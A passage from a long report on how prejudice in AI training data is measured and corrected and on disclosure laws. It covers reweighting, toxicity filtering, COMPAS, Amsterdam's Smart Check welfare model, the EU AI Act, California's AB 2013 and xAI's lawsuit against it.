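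For training software that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others to get the same proportions. Their most successful version duplicates and drops borderline cases, on the theory that prejudice is most likely to have affected those. On American census data, this cut the gap between the rates at which a decision tree predicted high incomes for men and women from 16.5 percentage points to 3.3. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

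That loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because the researchers measured it against the original labels. A model that copied the firm's managers exactly and then swapped six men for six women would match the files in 88 cases instead of 100. It would be right about who was qualified in 90 cases with or without the swap. Kamiran and Calders concede that accuracy is a debatable standard when the labels come from a biased process, but they argue that any other standard requires assuming which labels are wrong.

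Their method also depends on such an assumption. The firm's file doesn't show how many of the women were qualified, and if only 10 were, reweighting would distort a sound file. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders address part of this problem in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*. They point out that other attributes, such as education, may explain some of the gap between two groups, and that earlier techniques tried to remove all of it.

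### Removing proxies and adding counterfactual examples

Kamiran and Calders removed the protected attribute from four datasets. A decision tree's parity gap then fell from 34.9 points to 17.9 on one of them, a Dutch census, but changed by about two points or less on the other three. Removing the columns most closely related to the protected attribute, one after another, reduced the gap further but also lowered accuracy. On the American census data, almost every combination of the other techniques gave a better trade-off between parity and accuracy.

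Developers can also add counterfactual examples, which are copies of real records with the protected attribute changed. Suppose the firm copied all 100 files, swapped the sex in each copy and kept the label. The 30 qualified men whom the managers hired would also appear as 30 qualified women with the same label. In the combined data, 80% of the qualified people of each sex would be labeled as hired, and a model that used only sex and qualification would treat qualified men and women alike.

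This remedy also fails if the copies keep their club membership. The share of qualified members hired would still be 57% for both sexes, so the model would keep marking members down, and most of the members among real applicants would still be women. The copies have to change club membership along with sex, so someone has to notice that the club is a proxy. In cover letters, swapping "he" and "she" is easy, but a name, a school and a hobby may need to change too.

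### Filtering what a language model reads

Developers of language models mostly correct web text by deleting documents. *What Are They Filtering Out?* surveyed 55 technical reports and identified eight strategies for filtering out harmful text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of such filters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 medium-sized models on different selections of text, including versions of C4 without the documents that scored above a given threshold on the toxicity detector Perspective.

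| Documents removed | Share of C4 left | Change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7% |

Models trained on text heavily filtered for toxicity produced less toxic text, but they were worse at recognising toxicity, which matters if a company wants to use them to moderate a forum. The model that recognised toxicity best was trained on data from which the least toxic documents had been removed. Toxicity filtering also lowered question-answering scores, though this may simply be because it left less text to train on. Filtering for quality improved most question-answering scores but increased toxic output.

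Toxicity is also a poor measure of prejudice, because a model can produce no insults and still assign worse jobs to speakers of a particular dialect. When Longpre and colleagues removed books from another corpus, the Pile, toxic output fell overall, but the score on prompts about gender, race and religion fell only from 4.6 to 4.0, which is within the margin of error.

Deleting toxic text may be counterproductive if developers plan to tune the model afterwards. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and tested them with prompts about 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities. The table gives the toxicity of the answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

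| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from the direction that corresponds to toxicity while it writes. Li and colleagues argue that a model that has read little toxic text mixes up toxicity with other concepts, so it is hard to suppress toxicity without damaging the others. Simple classifiers could indeed detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan posts. The benefit of steering shrank when these posts made up more than 10% of the data, and the best share could be quite different for a large model.

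The effect of toxic text probably depends on when a model is trained on it. In *DATE-LM* (2025), existing models became less safe when a small proportion of unsafe examples was added to their further training. On one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave unsafe answers 40.7% of the time with those examples and 32.0% without them. No corrective training followed, whereas Li and colleagues measured the benefit of toxic text after such a correction.

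*Deep Ignorance* (2025) may explain some of the conflicting results. When text related to biological threats was filtered out, models still lacked that knowledge even after people tampered with them. Filtering out toxic text did not give lasting protection, and sometimes made models easier to manipulate after safety training. A model cannot easily reconstruct specialised knowledge it never acquired, but it can assemble an insult from ordinary words. Prejudice may be more like the insult, though the experiments did not test this.

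Image generators show a similar limit. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a model trained on a dataset stripped of all detected unsafe pictures still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time. Later fine-tuning raised this to 25.3%, a larger increase than in models whose training data had kept some unsafe pictures. A developer who publishes a pretraining filter therefore discloses little about how the finished product behaves.

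Developers can rewrite toxic text instead of deleting it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting substantially reduced toxicity with hardly any effect on performance in other tasks, but also weakened tone, sarcasm and emotional force. Rewriting could keep more of what minorities write about themselves than filtering by word lists, which deletes whole pages. Filtering can also disadvantage these groups after training, because many developers add a guardrail, a second model that screens a chatbot's inputs and answers. Stranisci and colleagues tested three guardrails on sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged. Meta's Llama Guard marked as unsafe 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people.

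### Choosing what to correct towards

Complete knowledge of the data does not settle which gap to close. The classic dispute concerns COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, because the quantities they were arguing about are tied together:

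FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR, the false alarm rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk. FNR, the miss rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it rates low-risk. PPV, or precision, is the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct. The base rate *p* is the share of the group that will reoffend.

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%.

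| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% |

In both groups the tool catches 80% of reoffenders, and 80% of its high-risk ratings are correct. Yet a person who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly rated high-risk in the group with the higher base rate. To equalise the false alarm rates, the developers would have to let precision or the miss rate differ between the groups. They can equalise all three only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

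In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the tool had equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups, these base rates alone would make the false alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The tool also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the difference in false alarm rates.

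The identity takes the labels as given, but label bias in arrest records may account for some of the difference in base rates. The hypothetical firm is an extreme case. According to its files, 50% of the men and 25% of the women deserved to be hired, so no model could equalise every measure. In fact, half of each group was qualified, and a model that picked exactly those people would equalise all the measures. Auditors should check the labels before accepting that a conflict is unavoidable.

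Where the conflict is real, the law or the purpose of the system can often settle it. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates are well suited to employment and admissions, where a rule may require them or an institution may want them, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. The choice also depends on how a rating is used. False alarms do the most harm if a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, but if it leads to extra support, the people the tool misses lose out. Sometimes a court decides the matter. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, even though men had historically had more road accidents.

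*Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a report on algorithms and discrimination from Eindhoven University of Technology, observes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how closely the statistical measures match the legal test for discrimination. Dutch authorities had issued several guides by then, including one from Amsterdam, which was testing these methods on its welfare applicants.

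### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Independent evaluations of systems that public bodies use are rare, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits one at a public employment agency. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, is unusually well documented because the city opened it to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. They published their joint investigation in June 2025.

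Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. In that scandal, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and Amsterdam wanted to do better. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the money, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Smart Check would take over the first screening from caseworkers and send fewer people to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes.

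The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual features. The labels were a weaker point. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that they came from past investigations, which the city admitted involved subjective judgement. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

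The figures for the original model show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the others. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

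In 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators reviewed the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. By contrast, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

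The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality, much as in the example of the firm. They gave more weight to Western applicants whom investigators had judged worth investigating and less to non-Western ones, and did the reverse for the other applicants. When the city repeated the test, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants had almost disappeared. But the gap in the reliability of flags grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

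Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot satisfy all the fairness measures at once. Lighthouse Reports makes a stronger claim, that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, but a better model could still narrow several gaps together.

Some of the city's advisers had objected before the model went live. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables. In March 2022 it called for an end to the project, arguing that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote that balancing the data by nationality would not protect groups such as migrant women in particular postcodes, and that biases against them would be hard to detect. He also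 doubted that a city should judge people by other people's past behaviour at all. The city's data-protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered almost 1,600 applications. This time the bias was reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'.

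The model flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which over half the cases deserved investigation. This made the threshold too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found no equally simple explanation for the reversal. Chance may have contributed, because the figures are based only on the wrongly flagged people in a fairly small sample. The investigators may also have contributed, because they judged subjectively which flags were wrong.

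Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to keep testing for about another year. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Whether transparency failed or worked

De Zwart sees the case as a failure of the whole approach. He says in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, that the city "used all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" yet carried on with "fundamentally a bad idea". Openness gave the Participation Council information but no power to stop the project. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, learned of the project only in March 2023, after developers had worked on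 it for years. Nobody could predict from the features, weights and test results what the model would do to real applicants that summer.

On the other reading, transparency worked as its supporters intend. Amsterdam measured bias, found it twice, and stopped after a few months. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and it suspended the system only after outsiders investigated. Amsterdam immediately answered the journalists' request for documents and code. European privacy law prevented it from handing over applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls this arrangement a first, as far as its reporters know. The journalists had to trust the city, which could have invented the numbers and could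 not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The second reading better explains why the pilot ended. The city's own measurements showed the bias, and a politician acted on them about 18 months before the investigation appeared. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found an algorithm with "enormous bias" very difficult to justify and that other parties would rightly have criticised him, so the prospect of public scrutiny probably played a part. But de Zwart is right that none of this made the model fair. It was still biased when the city used it on new applicants, even though the city had corrected the data.

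Public disclosure was also less complete than the journalists' access suggests. The city's entry for Smart Check, on the *Researchworthiness* page of the national Algorithm Register, was last changed in September 2025 and lists it as "out of use". The entry still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it omits the pilot's results.

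When Amsterdam stopped the model, applications went back to the caseworkers. The city had discovered their bias against women and Dutch people only because it was building an algorithm. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that returning to the caseworkers was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

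## Laws that require disclosure and what developers have published

Amsterdam opened Smart Check to outsiders by choice. Most AI developers are companies with commercial reasons to say little about their data, and the European Union and California now require some of them to disclose more. European law also requires the makers of certain systems to check their data for bias, but the resulting documents go to regulators. The public summaries mostly cover where the data came from and who has rights to it.

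| Rule | Who must comply | What they must produce | Who can see it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 and Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems | An examination of the data for bias, and a record of data and design choices | Authorities | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose models | A summary of the training content | Everyone | 2 August 2025, enforced since 2 August 2026 |
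| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | A summary covering twelve topics | Everyone | 1 January 2026 |

### The duty to look for bias

Article 10 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that learn from data. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions. The hypothetical firm's model for scoring applicants would count as high-risk, and a system like Smart Check probably would too. The provider must comply with Article 10. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. For the firm's model, that would normally be the supplier.

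The provider needs procedures that cover where the data came from, why they were originally collected, how they were labelled and cleaned, and what the provider assumes they measure. It must examine the data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it identifies. Article 4a lets it use sensitive personal data for this purpose under strict conditions.

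The requirement to state assumptions could expose label bias. The firm's supplier would have to state that it treats "hired" as meaning "qualified", which would give readers a reason to ask how the managers chose whom to hire.

Article 10 is less definite about how good the data must be. It requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors in view of the system's purpose, but sets no numerical threshold for either. The supplier could argue that correctly recorded hiring decisions contain no errors, while a regulator could reply that those decisions are a faulty measure of ability.

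*Annex IV* lists what the provider must document. Several items match the design choices that caused trouble in earlier cases:

- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people on whom the system will be used
- what the system is designed to optimise for
- datasheets on the training data, covering their origin, selection, labelling and cleaning
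- tests for potentially discriminatory impacts, with dated and signed reports
- the system's accuracy for specific groups, and foreseeable sources of discrimination

Under these rules, the maker of the American health-care algorithm would have had to state that it had optimised the algorithm to predict cost, and explain why. Annex IV does not specifically require a description of the annotators, or of equally accurate models that the developers rejected. But the provider must record trade-offs it made to comply with the law, which might reveal some of the rejected models.

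These provisions would not give a rejected applicant the right to read any of this. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, expect companies to meet most of the Act's requirements through internal and confidential documents. There is no record of compliance yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for Annex III uses, and a guide by the consultancy ADVISORI, *Training data, bias detection and data quality for high-risk AI systems*, gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which authorities can enforce Article 10.

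### The European summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Providers of open-source models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form of the summary. Providers have had to publish a summary with each new model since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, they have until 2 August 2027.

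The notice lists five purposes: copyright, data protection, non-discrimination, research and fair competition. Authors and publishers need to know whether a company used their work before they can enforce their rights. The Commission reasons that the summary can help prevent discrimination indirectly, because companies that build products on a general-purpose model may use it to assess the diversity of the model's data and then take preventive steps. The recital that explains the duty mentions copyright holders but not bias.

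The template reflects the same priorities. The table compares what someone looking for prejudice would want to know with what providers must disclose.

| Information relevant to prejudice | What the template requires |
|---|---|
| How much each source contributes | Only the total size for each type of data, in three broad ranges |
| Which languages the data cover | A description, with a focus on official EU languages |
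| Which people and regions the data represent | A description if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give, and a description of the content of crawled websites |
| Which websites the provider crawled | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or fewer for small companies |
| Who labelled data or rated answers | A general account of such data, with no specific question about the people |
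| Which models wrote synthetic data | The names of models on the market, and information about any others |
| What the provider filtered out | Measures against illegal content, but not other choices about which data to keep |

The names of public datasets may be the most useful part of the summary. Providers must list every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, so a reader who finds C4 or LAION on the list can look up the published audits. But providers do not have to state how much of the training data came from each dataset. The middle size range for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. Two models trained on different proportions of the same datasets could have identical summaries, and Feng and colleagues' experiments with partisan news suggest that even small differences in proportion can affect a model's behaviour.

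Because the summary excludes ordinary data selection, a provider might be able to leave out a filter like C4's word list, which targeted offensive words rather than illegal content. That list affected African American English most. The field for synthetic data is more promising, because an auditor can use it to identify which other model to test for traits that subliminal learning could pass on.

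The Commission does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of their data or the details of how they curate it, because it wanted to protect trade secrets. It requires even less disclosure for data licensed from rights holders, because the rights holders already know about the licence. That makes sense for copyright, but the people shown or described in licensed data are usually not parties to the licence.

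The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and can order changes. It will not check whether the provider used a particular work. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### California's twelve topics

California passed AB 2013, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act, in September 2024. It covers systems released since 1 January 2022, free or paid, and exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets before they release a new system or a substantial update. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article, goes through the required topics:

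- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be an estimate or a range
- the types of data
- whether the datasets contain material under copyright or other intellectual property rights
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they contain personal information
- whether they contain aggregate information about consumers
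- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them
- when the developer collected them
- when it first used them
- whether it used synthetic data

Bias is not one of the twelve topics. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law* (Sokhansanj, 2026), an analysis published in January, confirms that the law does not require developers to report bias or what they did about it. Their answers on sources and cleaning could still reveal something, since an honest answer about cleaning would mention a filter like C4's word list. But the law does not define how detailed a high-level summary must be, and California's attorney general had not issued any guidance when Sokhansanj wrote. The law also has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

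### A different meaning of "bias" in federal purchasing

The American federal government's rules on biased AI concern ideology. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology and gives manipulating how a model's output represents race or sex as one example.

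Correcting one kind of bias could therefore count as introducing the other. Stable Diffusion, for example, drew few women when asked for engineers. If a developer instructed a chatbot to include more women in such pictures, many researchers would say the developer had reduced bias, while a federal buyer might say the developer had introduced it. The order lets sellers show compliance by disclosing documents such as the system prompt and test results, and directs officials to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. Its transparency provisions concern the developer's instructions and judgements more than the data.

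### Grading the European summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues built the first detailed method for judging the European summaries. Its 242 checks each assess one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a summary's transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up its usefulness score. An evaluator gives 1 point if the information is sufficient, half a point if it is partly sufficient and none if it is missing or unclear. Important checks count for more, and those that do not apply are left out. The method converts the results to percentages and then to grades from A+ to F.

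In January 2026 the researchers looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers, and a document on Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
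| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". However, it had not labelled the document as the summary required by law, and it has until August 2027 to publish one because Phi-4 dates from 2024.

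A summary can get a high grade for usefulness even if readers can't use it to judge the data for prejudice. Bria AI trained its image generator only on licensed pictures, for which the template requires very little information, so its summary could earn an A without describing who appears in them. Bielik's summary got a lower grade but contains more information relevant to prejudice. Its developers used an optional field to explain that the data focus on Polish and EU law and administration, and include Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two minority languages of Poland.

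The grades are also a limited measure of legal compliance. The researchers treat optional fields as mandatory to reward providers who do more than the minimum. They chose the weights themselves, and one checked the other's scores instead of scoring independently. Correctness is especially hard for outsiders to assess when the provider keeps the training data private.

### After enforcement began

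The large developers published little until the Commission gained the power to fine them. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026), Blankvoort and colleagues suggested that companies were exploiting the year between the start of the duty and its enforcement. On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which includes two of those researchers, reported 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The post gives evaluations of 38 of them. Most got about a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

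The lab complained mainly about missing details. Most providers named Common Crawl as a source but did not say which of its dated snapshots they used. None listed the websites they crawled, although the template requires it. Some wording was too vague to commit the company to anything. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content. Google published one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that showed important differences between related models.

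These complaints mostly reflect the interests of copyright holders, but the same gaps also make it harder to audit the data for bias. Without the snapshot or the list of websites, an auditor cannot rebuild the data the way Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4, or count how many pages came from each country or community.

The lab's count of 20 missing summaries depends on its reading of the law. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab acknowledges that Luna's summary might cover both if Sol is a modified version of Luna that does not differ significantly from it. The Commission's notice allows several models to share a summary if its content would be identical for each.

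Both numbers have since risen. A later version of the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, six, all from European developers, got an A or A+ for transparency. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+ for usefulness, including those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro got a C. In August the lab had found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, but the tracker now also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

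Enforcement, or the prospect of it, seems to have led companies to publish summaries. The number rose from four or five in January to 39 in August, though some of the increase reflects new models. The largest companies have not yet published much detail. According to the tracker, the AI Office is now investigating whether providers comply.

### The disclosures in California

OpenAI and Anthropic posted their California disclosures around the time the law took effect. Sokhansanj describes both as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI also says it began collecting data around 2018.

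A reader can learn little about bias from these categories. They show that human trainers contributed, but not the trainers' backgrounds or instructions. "Public material" could mean edited encyclopaedia articles or anonymous forum posts. The description also covers all of OpenAI's systems together, so a customer could not use it to decide which of two OpenAI models to trust with job applications.

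### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each item a company adequately disclosed. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, close to the 37 of 2023, but part of the decline comes from changes in how the index measures transparency. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

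The two earlier editions used the same 100 indicators, but Wan and colleagues rewrote the list for 2025. They made some indicators more specific, merged others, and added new ones on subjects such as how companies acquire data. They also scored companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. In 2024 every company that took part submitted its own report, and much of that year's improvement came from facts that companies first made public in those reports. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

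Companies therefore did not necessarily disclose about a third less than the year before, but some did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14, compared with 2 for Amazon and 5 for Anthropic. A change in the indicators alone would not easily explain such different results, although Mistral's fall may partly reflect the lack of a report.

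The index is also only loosely related to prejudice. Twenty of its indicators concern training data. They cover the five largest sources of each kind, the mix of languages and subjects, the instructions for people who produce data, and where those people work and what they earn. None covers how the data represent different groups of people. Bias used to be one of the unintentional harms in the risk indicators, but the 2025 edition merges those harms with deliberate misuse and other risks, so a company may be able to earn the point without publishing a test for bias.

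Wan and colleagues found that five leading companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored in the middle, and suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. The grades for the European summaries fit this explanation, since most large developers have now published something, though few have published much.

### The constitutional challenge to AB 2013

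xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, makes the chatbot Grok. Its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argues that information about datasets is valuable because it is not public.

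The trade-secret argument relies on the Fifth Amendment, which prohibits the government from taking private property without compensation. American courts can treat a trade secret as property if its owner had good reason to expect it would stay confidential. Sokhansanj notes that the law's coverage of older models could help xAI, because a company that released a model in 2022 had no warning that it would have to describe the data. In its appeal, xAI adds that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect for their own models.

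California replies that it wants only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic support California's position. If the state accepts them as adequate, xAI will have to explain why its own summary would be more damaging.

xAI also argues that the law violates its right to free speech by compelling it to speak about how it builds Grok. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and fits that purpose closely. California regards the summaries as factual information about a product, which governments can require under a more lenient test. xAI argues separately that the law is too vague.

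xAI suggests that worries about bias were part of the reason for the law, and that the law therefore involves a political controversy rather than plain facts. Sokhansanj is sceptical, because the law requires facts about data and no statement about bias. California argues in its appeal brief that these facts help people compare systems and assess where their biases might come from. Sokhansanj's and California's points are compatible, because a company can list its sources without taking a view on whether they are prejudiced, and readers can then draw their own conclusions.

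The detail that makes a summary useful to readers can also expose a developer's secrets, which puts California in an awkward position. A summary that named datasets such as LAION would lead people to published evidence of bias, but it would also give xAI a better claim that it had lost a secret. Summaries as general as OpenAI's reveal few secrets but do little to help anyone find the source of a bias. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises xAI's further argument that the only interest California had put forward in the lower court was "consumer curiosity", and that this is not enough to justify the law.

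In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in Los Angeles refused to block enforcement while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a test between the strict and lenient ones. He criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" in his order, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He was deciding whether xAI was likely to win, and left the constitutional questions open.

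xAI took the refusal to the federal appeals court for the region, the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, sided with California. Its brief, described on the institute's page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that provide accurate information about commercial products, and that AB 2013 does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

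The judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for the company could undo other disclosure laws. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still had to post their summaries.

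## Whether disclosure leads to change

Even if the courts uphold AB 2013, a published summary can make a model fairer only if someone acts on it. That requires a reader who understands the summary, a standard for judging what it describes, and the power to make the developer correct faults. Suppose the hypothetical firm publishes its past hiring rates, 50% for men and 25% for women. A woman the firm rejected may find the page but not realise that a model could copy the difference. Even if she does, she needs a rule for how large a difference is too large, and a regulator or court that will hear her complaint.

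### Why publication may not be enough

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) describes ten limits of transparency and disputes the common assumption that people who can see into a system can understand and govern it. At St George's, for example, the admissions program ran for years even though some of the staff knew what it contained. *Transparent to whom* adds that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

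Advocates of data disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels on food. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine how those labels work in practice, conclude that AI laws have the same flaws, and describe three gaps.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and what it makes developers disclose. An auditor needs the whole dataset or a large random sample to judge how well it represents the people a system will serve, but AB 2013 and the EU template require only descriptions. A California legislative committee saw AB 2013 as a way to reduce bias, but legislators cut the required disclosure from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" to meet industry objections.

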